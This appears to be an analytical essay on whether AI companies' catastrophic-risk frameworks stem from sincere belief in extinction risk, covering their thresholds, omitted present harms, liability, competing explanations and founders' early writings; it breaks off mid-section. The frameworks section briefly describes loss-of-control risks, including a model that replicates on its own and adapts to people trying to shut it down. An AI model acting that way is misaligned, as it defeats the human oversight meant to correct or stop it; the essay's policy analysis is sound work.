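# Belief in extreme risk as a reason for AI companies' catastrophic-risk frameworks

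## What the three frameworks cover and what they leave out

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities that would make its models dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will apply when a model crosses one. Three of the best-known, none of them required by law, are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (published in September 2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024).

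The frameworks cover catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. Extreme risk, the worst end of that range, means human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. One simple explanation for the frameworks is that the companies' founders and staff wrote them because they believed AI could cause either outcome. A difficulty for this explanation is that the same companies have contested legal liability for injuries that people blame on their products today.

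### The risks in the first versions

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A footnote adds that the worst cases could go well beyond this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the same dollar figure, but it describes the human harm as severe harm to or death of "many individuals", and it includes existential risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no such figure and refers to "severe risks" without specifying their scale.

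These thresholds are far below extinction. A policy that applies to risks of a few thousand deaths or more would make sense to someone who worries about terrorism and has never thought about AI takeover.

The companies also grouped the dangers differently. In the table below, effective compute is roughly the computing power a training run would have needed without improved techniques, so both better techniques and more chips increase it.

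| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks; models that act and copy themselves autonomously | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Misuse of autonomous models; biological attacks; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
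| Thresholds | AI Safety Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Timing of tests | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Continual, including at any rise of more than twofold | Aim: every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No release above medium; no further development above high | Hold release or development, or add protocols such as sharper tests |

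The columns differ most on loss of control, the danger closest to a belief in extreme risk. Anthropic wrote that autonomous systems could become a source of catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". OpenAI assigned its critical level to a model that could survive and replicate on its own, and warned that such a model might adapt to people trying to shut it down. Google DeepMind set no separate threshold for loss of control. It defined its autonomy domain as the misuse of capable agents by people, and listed "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans, for future versions. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) did, however, name "unmanageable escalation of AI capabilities" as a concern behind the thresholds for automated research.

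### One threshold, from test to decision

The frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model shows a stated capability. Help with biological weapons is a good example of such a capability, since all three companies set a threshold for it and Anthropic described the steps at length.

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with access to only search engines and textbooks.

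"Substantially" cannot be measured directly, so Anthropic planned to develop a test in stages. Biosecurity experts would first describe who might attempt which kinds of attack and where they would get stuck. Anthropic would then define which model capabilities would help them past those obstacles, and choose measurable warning signs of those capabilities. A quick multiple-choice test might come first, with harder and slower tests only for models that did well on it. Refusals would not count in a model's favour at this stage, because someone who stole the model could probably train it to stop refusing for less than 1% of the original training cost.

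Anthropic timed its tests to catch a model before it became dangerous. Suppose a warning test trips at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. A model that falls just short of tripping it will be tested again before its effective compute has grown more than fourfold, when it is at most about two-thirds of the way to the dangerous level. However, in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

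If a model sets off the test and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and training continues. The measures should make criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and make theft expensive for states. If the measures are not ready, training pauses while staff work out whether the alarm was false. If it was, they write a better test and amend the policy. Otherwise, training stays paused until the measures are ready, and if the model has already overshot the threshold, the company locks down the weights and its chief executive and head of security meet to consider deleting them.

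The decision to release a model depends on a separate test. Outside specialists and prompt engineers spend at least dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the model, this time with every safeguard running. Anthropic promised not to deploy the model unless these testers failed.

OpenAI addressed the same danger by scoring each model twice, before and after safeguards. A model that could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course make a known biological threat would score high. OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it until safeguards brought the second score down to medium. An internal team would run the tests, a Safety Advisory Group would review them, and the chief executive or a delegate would make a decision that the board could reverse. Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that significantly helps an amateur develop a known biological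 threat, and another at a model that helps an expert develop a new one.

Under all three frameworks, the company decided whether the "if" condition had been met. OpenAI promised independent audits of its scores, at intervals that its own advisory group would set, but nobody outside any of the companies had a veto.

### Harms outside the thresholds

Present harm means injury that AI products already cause to identifiable people. Four kinds come up repeatedly in disputes over AI: self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, defamation by a model's made-up statements, discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the use of copyrighted work without permission. None of these harms, as individuals ordinarily suffer them, could push a model over a threshold in the first versions of the three frameworks.

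The texts explicitly leave discrimination to the companies' other work. Anthropic said its policy would complement other work on bias, misinformation, toxicity and customer privacy. OpenAI likewise called its framework one piece of a wider approach that included mitigating "bias, hallucination, and misuse". Most AI defamation would arise from hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, so defamation also falls outside the frameworks.

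The frameworks leave out self-harm because of its scale and copyright because of its subject. A case of self-harm may cause one death, but not thousands, and a copyright claim, however large, doesn't involve weapons, hacking or a model that escapes its developer. Google DeepMind's exclusion has more to do with timing. Dragan and colleagues described the risks its framework addresses as "beyond the reach of present-day models", which rules out harms that those models already cause.

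A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to thousands of deaths without any single dramatic event. Anthropic's definition excluded most such cumulative harm because it required direct causation and set aside "broader societal processes" in which AI plays an indirect part. OpenAI's definition was looser, and a large number of separate suicides could arguably meet it. But OpenAI attached its rules to the four categories in the table, and none of them measured what a chatbot does to a vulnerable user. Persuasion came closest, since its critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, but OpenAI's reasons and sample tests dealt with elections, state secrets, political opinions and phishing emails rather than self-harm.

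Anthropic's text addresses ordinary harms only in its baseline measures for ASL-2 models. These included a use policy restricting content that could cause "direct and severe harm to individuals", refusal training, and a way for users to report problems. Anthropic explained these measures by citing the "trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks" of current products. The measures applied routinely, however, and no number of reports of such harm would by itself have raised a model's level or paused its training.

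These omissions do not mean that the companies did nothing about present harms. In an account of its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor products and take enforcement action, separately from the team that tracks catastrophic risk. The texts show that the work was divided between teams, but the frameworks contain almost nothing on how well the other teams did theirs.

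### The versions in force

As of late 2026, the latest versions appear to be Anthropic's version 3.4 (effective July 8, 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (dated April 15, 2025), and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (dated September 22, 2025). The companies have changed a good deal in these versions, including how firmly they promise to stop, but the frameworks still don't cover present harms. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still complements Google's other responsibility practices.

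OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now has three tracked categories, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework. It now tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The novelty criterion alone would probably rule out most defamation and discrimination, since both existed before AI.

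Companies are already applying these frameworks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the critical level for Astra, a model then in development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based that finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. A company's overall progress can therefore meet a framework's condition before any one of its products does.

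### Liability

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, when a court can order whoever is legally responsible to pay for it. The injured person or, after a death, the family or estate sues, usually against the company that built the model or the business that offered it to the user. To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must instead prove that the product had a defect, for example in its design or warnings, and under strict liability need not prove carelessness. Defamation, discrimination and copyright claims each have their own tests. The plaintiff usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A company that loses pays damages, sometimes through its insurer. The details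 vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The parents of a teenager who harmed himself after months of talking to a chatbot would have to connect the injury to something the company did or failed to do, and the company could point to an earlier illness or the teenager's own choices. A judge or jury would decide, whereas under a framework the company itself judges in advance whether a model is too dangerous. Breaking a voluntary policy does not ordinarily entitle an injured third party to compensation, though a lawyer might well use the policy to show what the company knew.

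### Four claims about belief

Debates about these frameworks involve at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may provide very little support for another. People tend to go from saying that the companies believed in extreme risk to saying that this belief is why the frameworks exist, and then to saying that the companies will therefore keep to them.

The belief claim is that the people who wrote and approved the frameworks sincerely believed advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. The frameworks are weak evidence for this, because a company with a commercial reason to sound serious could have written the same introductions. What these people wrote before they ran AI companies is better evidence. The other three claims depend on this one, because a belief that nobody held cannot have caused anything, but they could still be false if it is true.

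The publication claim is that belief in extreme risk caused the companies to publish their frameworks. To test it, we would have to work out what they would have done without that belief, at a time when governments were drafting their own proposals and asking for voluntary commitments. A chief executive can fear human extinction and still publish a safety policy in a given month because a minister asked for one.

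The content claim is that the belief shaped what went into the documents, and the texts count as evidence for or against it. Some passages are hard to explain without that belief. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that "imminent global catastrophe" was likely. One reason OpenAI gave for its critical level was that a model able to do AI research unaided might set off an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement. Other features fit the claim less well, such as thresholds that begin at thousands of deaths and Google DeepMind's decision to leave misaligned AI for later. The absence of present harms is ambiguous, because a drafter would leave them out if convinced of extreme risk, but also if they knew that another team handled them.

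The conduct claim is that the belief governed what the companies did afterwards, when keeping a promise meant delaying a product or losing ground to a competitor. The wording of a framework cannot establish this. A company might honour its thresholds only to protect its reputation, without anyone there believing in extreme risk. A leader who sincerely believes in the risk might also abandon the thresholds after deciding that humanity is safer if their company stays ahead.

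## Three explanations and what each predicts

People who argue about why AI companies warn of catastrophe usually offer one of three explanations: the leaders mean what they say, the warnings serve the companies' interests, or the leaders are sincere but their interests determine what they think the danger requires of them. If the belief explanation is right, all four claims at the end of the last section hold, at least roughly. Some people who favor the interest explanation deny that the leaders believe in extreme risk, while others allow that they may but think the belief makes no difference to what the companies do. If the third explanation is right, the belief claim is true, but the content and conduct claims should fail wherever meeting them would be expensive.

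### Belief

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejected as "clearly false" the suspicions that the companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract people from near-term harms, or to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they govern. He argued that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb", and that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as the people inside them. He also argued that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk by 2013, when he had no job in technology.

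Some staff have said the belief is sincere even while criticizing their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon is the better witness, because Hubinger still works for a company whose motives are in question, while Coxon was accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives and had little reason to flatter their executives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press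 but "express fear privately". However, he didn't name any of these executives, and he thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes.

If Coxon is right, executives fear more than they say in public, which is the opposite of hype. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, made a related argument about ordinary staff. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had published interviews about extinction with current and former employees of the big companies. Such interviews tend to feature former employees, which thezvi attributed to cultural pressure on current ones and, especially at Anthropic, a lack of permission to speak. A company that wanted to profit from alarm would presumably let its staff spread it. This is a reasonable argument against a crude marketing plot, but it doesn't rule out a careful one, since most companies like to control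 what employees say about their products, whatever the message.

### How independent the experts are

Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked, in three wordings, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean was about 18%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Alexander's "over half" is therefore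 correct, though only just, and so is his figure of 72% for those who wanted more work on AI safety.

The response rate was low, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds to this concern in its methods *FAQ* with data from the very similar 2023 survey. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Activists therefore probably did not produce the 2023 result. This evidence does not address the framing of the questions, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to. AI Impacts treats the answers as rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts.

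The survey gives less support to the claim that outsiders are *just as* worried as insiders. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. In the closest comparison, from 2023, the median answer was at least 5% among both industry and university respondents, which shows that worry extends well beyond the companies but not that it is equal. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the Palisade interviews, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, though, so they may be unusually worried.

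Alexander's argument doesn't really depend on academics being as worried as the companies. If many academics share the fear, the companies cannot have made it up. But a company could still exploit a fear that academics sincerely hold, so the survey is better evidence that the belief is reasonable than that any particular chief executive holds it.

Portfolio reports that 83% of the researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% in the manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% in powerful AI with badly set goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey, in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. According to Portfolio, 3% put existential risk first. The two surveys are compatible, since someone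 can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. But if the companies' frameworks had followed the typical researcher's concerns, they would have covered misinformation at some length, and they contain very little about it.

The researchers also disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it. The middle half of their answers ranges from 1% to 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania read this range as a sign that the field "can't agree on anything". When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

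Alexander is careless about Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. He writes that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 to warn about AI, but also that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which was true of Hinton only after he quit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) more accurately describes Hinton as having resigned from Google to speak freely. His time at Google makes him weaker evidence that outsiders share the fear, but he is probably better evidence that the fear is sincere, because he gave up a job over it. His estimates of the risk vary widely. Alexander cites a range of 10% to 50%, and in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable, adding that nobody knows how to estimate it.

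Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's witnesses, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, but had returned as a member of OpenAI's board by November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article called the people who fear extreme risk "a small world". Some of them are also connected through funding. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports the researcher Parker Thayer's finding that accounts which spread Coxon's resignation post belonged to people in the same funding networks as the AI firms. Two of the donors behind those networks, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are investors in Anthropic.

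Shared funding is a good reason to treat these people's views as less independent than their number suggests, but it doesn't show that they are pretending. It matters much less for the survey, which found its respondents through conference and journal records. In 2023 only about 10% of them said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

### Interest

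Commentators who doubt the companies begin with what the companies stand to gain. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked analysts and former officials about this, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution would please investors before the companies sold shares to the public. He thought the companies could also win over chipmakers and other partners by presenting themselves as the safest bet, putting smaller rivals at a disadvantage. He called it "genius" and said, "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector."

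Regulation could have the same effect. Ough sets out an argument in which public alarm leads to rules, the leading companies influence those rules, and compliance becomes too expensive for any newcomer to compete. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the alarm after Coxon's resignation a "psy op". On the conservative podcast *The Resurgent Doomers*, Erickson accused Anthropic of wanting Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before freely available models caught up.

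Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models and now works for an organisation that carries out such tests, made a more specific complaint. He told the Associated Press that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency, and instead planned to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, went further and claimed that Amodei's plans would give control of AI to people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. But according to its own summary, Amodei had already proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block both the training and the release of a model. A company that only wanted a friendly auditor would be unlikely to ask for that, though a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals might.

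Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, was more concerned that the warnings draw attention away from dangers that exist today, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press. The warnings could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Her point also applies to liability, because a legislature that spends its limited time on extinction may have little left for people injured by a chatbot.

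Rolfes thinks the supposed plot is "genius" and Alexander thinks it is "incredibly dumb", but the warnings had mixed results. Hot Air reports that Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, so the warnings did not frighten investors away, though they may not have attracted them either. The warnings were poorly received in Washington, where President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" and showed little interest in the new rules that were supposed to keep out competitors. Other people with money in AI have also rejected the alarm. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of excessive alarmism, and LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. If alarm were an obviously good way to sell AI, more of the industry would probably have tried it.

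Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Most of these critics were talking about the autumn of 2026, when share sales were under way or expected and an election was approaching. A share sale in 2026 can't explain frameworks published in 2023 and 2024, so the interest explanation needs a motive the companies already had in 2023, such as raising private investment or influencing the rules that governments were then drafting.

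In the other form of the interest explanation, company leaders can sincerely believe in extreme risk. Hot Air starts from the premise that even kind and generous people are self-interested "at some level", so you need to know where an organisation's interests lie to understand it. Amodei might worry about extinction, but on this view it would make little difference, because investors expect returns and a company that falls behind loses customers and staff. Showing that old warnings were sincere therefore cannot refute this version.

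The self-interest explanation can become too flexible. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a theory that AI leaders want to slow down because they have spent too much on a race that nobody can win. If warnings count as self-interested both when they bring in investment and when they give companies an excuse to spend less, it's hard to see what would count against the explanation.

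People who share the companies' stated fears may still distrust the companies' motives. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will that might otherwise have achieved something. Resignations like his are strong evidence of what the people who resigned believed, but much weaker evidence of what the executives who stayed believed.

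### Belief bent by interest

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusions that suit one's interests while believing one is following the evidence. For example, the founder of an AI company might fear that AI will kill everyone, but that fear alone doesn't determine what she should do. She could close the company, campaign for a ban, move more slowly than her rivals, accept heavy legal duties, or try to build the technology first and more safely, and there are arguments for each. If she looks harder for flaws in the options that would mean losing the company than in the others, she could come to see continuing to develop AI as her duty, without ever having to lie.

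People who otherwise have little in common hold versions of this view. *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a combative newsletter piece from The Dossier, grants that most people who warn about AI are "genuinely sincere" but calls Anthropic's form of the warning "commercially useful". Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes and were nonetheless "locked in a race to get there first". *What just happened?*, an essay from within the AI safety community, blames that community. It describes people who accepted arguments of the form "this will help AGI go well" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) and almost never objected when others misused them. If nobody objects, a company can justify nearly anything as a contribution to safety.

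Erickson's podcast plays clips of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and Vice President JD Vance asking why anyone who believed AI could end humanity would run an AI company. A serious answer is that if rivals will keep building AI anyway, a worried company may do more good by staying in the race, where it can develop safer methods, than by leaving it to people who worry less. Alexander accepts roughly this argument and denies that such companies must stop on their own. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". They disagree about ethics and strategy, but neither position implies that builders are faking their fear, so continuing to build AI does not show that these companies' leaders are insincere.

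The argument for staying in may be right, but it is very convenient for the people who make it. Irving, who takes the risk as seriously as almost anyone, thinks the companies overstate how much they depend on each other's cooperation and says they could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her salary is a reason to check her arguments more carefully, although it can't show that they are wrong.

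One way to look for beliefs bent by self-interest is to compare people who share the fear but differ in what they would lose by acting on it. If those with less to lose consistently conclude that the companies have more demanding duties, self-interest may be partly shaping people's conclusions. Kokotajlo, Irving and Coxon seem to fit this pattern, but sorting could also explain it. Even if everyone reasoned honestly, people who decide that the companies should stop are more likely to leave than those who decide otherwise. A better test would follow the same person over time to see whether the duties she recognised became less demanding as her company grew. Another would check whether a company uses the same standard of evidence when the conclusion would cost it money.

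### Where the predictions differ

If the explanations are vague, almost any record could fit almost any motive. The table therefore states each explanation precisely enough that a company's record could contradict it.

| | Belief | Interest | Belief bent by interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early writings | Specific warnings, some of them private, from before the author had a company | Few warnings until there were investors or regulators to impress | Specific early warnings, but remedies that become more convenient once the author runs a company |
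| Drafting | Safety staff begin without outside pressure and set limits that could stop the company's own models | Work begins when governments or customers ask for it, and the limits are vague or distant | Safety staff write in earnest, but exceptions appear where a limit would cost most |
| Costly choices | The company sometimes gives up money or its lead when nobody is forcing it to | The company gives up little unless law, customers or bad publicity force it | The company accepts short delays but loosens its promises when rivals get close |
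| Liability | The company accepts liability for catastrophes; no firm prediction about present harm | The company fights any liability that would be expensive | The company supports light rules on catastrophe and opposes liability as a threat to its mission |

Early writings can be strong evidence against the claim that the leaders never believed in the danger. They can't show whether that belief was distorted, because we would expect early warnings either way, and they have no bearing on the claim that companies put profit first whatever their leaders believe. Choices that hurt the company are more useful evidence, especially when nobody outside was pressing for them. The drafting of the frameworks is probably the least useful, because a company can respond to a government's request and still have a sincere motive.

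On the liability row, someone who fears extinction need not have any particular view about who should pay when a chatbot defames a person, so opposing that kind of liability doesn't show hypocrisy. Opposition to liability for *catastrophic* harm is more revealing, because a company that believed its warnings would be asking to be excused from paying for the harm it warned about. Even then, it might sincerely think that a different kind of rule would prevent more harm.

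### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would not pay its price. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

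- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: paying at the outset, for instance to build testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: paying over time, as with continuing checks on a system.
- Reducible costs: paying at the outset but perhaps earning some of the money back, as with research into how models work that also improves the product.

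A frontier safety framework mostly constrains a company through the penalty for breaking it later. Publishing one takes little effort, and the strength of the constraint depends on whether outsiders can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Each company judged its own models and could revise its own policy, so the constraint was fairly weak. The staff and tests behind a framework are a real expense, but a large company might want many of those tests anyway, to avoid embarrassing products.

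An action is stronger evidence of a motive when a company without that motive would lose more by taking it. Suppose a company delays a model by six weeks, as Amodei said Anthropic had done with one in 2026. If a rival used those weeks to take its customers, the delay would be strong evidence of the motive. If the company needed the time anyway to fix security holes that its customers cared about, a purely commercial firm would have waited too. Observers rarely know which happened, because the company has most of the relevant information and a strong incentive to describe its decision as a sacrifice.

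An early warning can be good evidence of belief even if it required almost no sacrifice, provided the speaker had no reason to fake it. Someone without an AI company who took part in a long discussion of AI risk in 2013 gave up almost nothing, but also had little to gain from pretending to be worried. The same words become weaker evidence once they can raise money or influence a law.

### Combining the evidence

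Bayes' rule can combine evidence that points in different directions. We start with the odds that a leader is sincere rather than insincere, which here means not believing in extreme risk. For each new fact, we divide the chance of seeing it if the leader is sincere by the chance of seeing it if the leader is insincere, then multiply the odds by the result. The percentages below are invented to show the method and are not estimates of any real person.

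| | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Odds afterwards, sincere to insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | 1 to 1 |
| Warned about AI before having a company | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Published a cheap safety policy | 90% | 80% | about 3.4 to 1 |
| Broke an important promise in it | 20% | 60% | about 1.1 to 1 |

A sincere leader is three times as likely as an insincere one to give the early warning, so the warning triples the odds of sincerity. The policy barely changes the odds, because nearly every leader, sincere or not, would publish one. The broken promise is three times as likely from an insincere leader, so it cancels out the early warning. The odds end at 1.125 to 1, or about a 53% chance of sincerity, close to where they began.

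The answer depends heavily on the last row. Suppose sincere leaders also often break promises, because they fear a reckless rival will get ahead, so a broken promise is only 1.5 times as likely from an insincere leader as from a sincere one. The odds then end at 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about sincerity because they disagree about how a frightened person behaves in a race.

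We also risk counting the same evidence twice. The multiplication works only if each fact adds information that the others don't already provide. If a founder repeats one argument in five interviews, treating the interviews as five independent warnings would wrongly multiply the odds by 243.

The table also leaves out bent belief, meaning belief in the danger that has been bent by self-interest. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely. Suppose also that a leader with bent belief would warn early and publish a policy as often as a plainly sincere leader, but would break the promise as often as an insincere one. After the leader has done all three, the probability of bent belief is about 61%, plain belief 20% and insincerity 18%. The probability that the leader believes in the danger, in either form, has risen from two-thirds to about 82%, even though the leader broke the promise.

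Bent belief ends up so probable here partly because the invented numbers let it fit every fact, but a different record could have counted against it. If the leader had kept an expensive promise instead, the probability of that would have been 80% under plain belief and 40% under each of the other two explanations. Plain belief would then have ended at about 61% and bent belief at 30%.

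## What the founders wrote before they ran AI companies

The early texts by people who later ran AI companies or shaped their frameworks date from 2008 to 2017, and the writers agreed less than we might expect. Shane Legg and Sam Altman wrote plainly about human extinction. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky also discussed it, but in the conversations recorded in 2013 and 2014 they mostly argued with people who were more afraid than they were.

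### Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Of his three early texts, only his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is clearly older than the company. Most of it is mathematics about an idealised agent that could pursue goals in almost any environment. Near the end, Legg argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. He had no company or product to promote at the time. He did win a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, but he probably didn't write the thesis for the money.

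In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered a list of questions about AI risk that someone was emailing to experts. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", on the question's assumption of "badly done AI". He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Since he didn't give the chance that AI would be done badly, his overall estimate for that first year could have been well below 5%.

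Legg was also unconvinced that researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build it, because he thought nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work. This was a convenient view for someone building AI. But he also wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk, and he worried that companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously.

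Most investors would probably not have liked hearing that a start-up was working on the century's greatest danger, but a few might have. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in DeepMind, also donated to the Singularity Institute. The 2011 answers are therefore weaker evidence than the thesis, though Legg's doubts about the safety-first approach suggest that he wasn't simply telling such investors what they wanted to hear.

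On December 31, 2011, Legg published a forecast for human-level AGI. He used a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and put the most likely year at 2025 and the average at 2028. He said he was leaving the forecast unchanged "once again", so he had made it earlier, possibly before DeepMind existed. The forecast doesn't warn about extinction, but together with his other answers, it shows that he expected the danger to arrive during his own career, which gave him a practical reason to care about it.

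Hassabis designed video games and did research in neuroscience before DeepMind, and no text in which he warned of extreme risk before 2010 seems to have come to light. He made his better-known remarks on superintelligence, such as those on a conference panel in January 2017, after Google bought the company. He presumably knew the argument for extreme risk, since he chose a co-founder who had already written about the danger, but this does not show that he accepted it.

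Suleyman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic also seem to have left no public warnings from before they worked in AI. We can infer little from this about what they believed, because hardly anyone wrote about extinction from AI in those years, and even a founder who feared it would probably have left no record.

### Dario Amodei's conversation with MIRI

Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing AI risk by 2013, but doesn't say which side he was on. On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, at a meeting with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, but cautions in its summary of the meeting that it edited and paraphrased the conversation,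 so the wording may not always be Amodei's.

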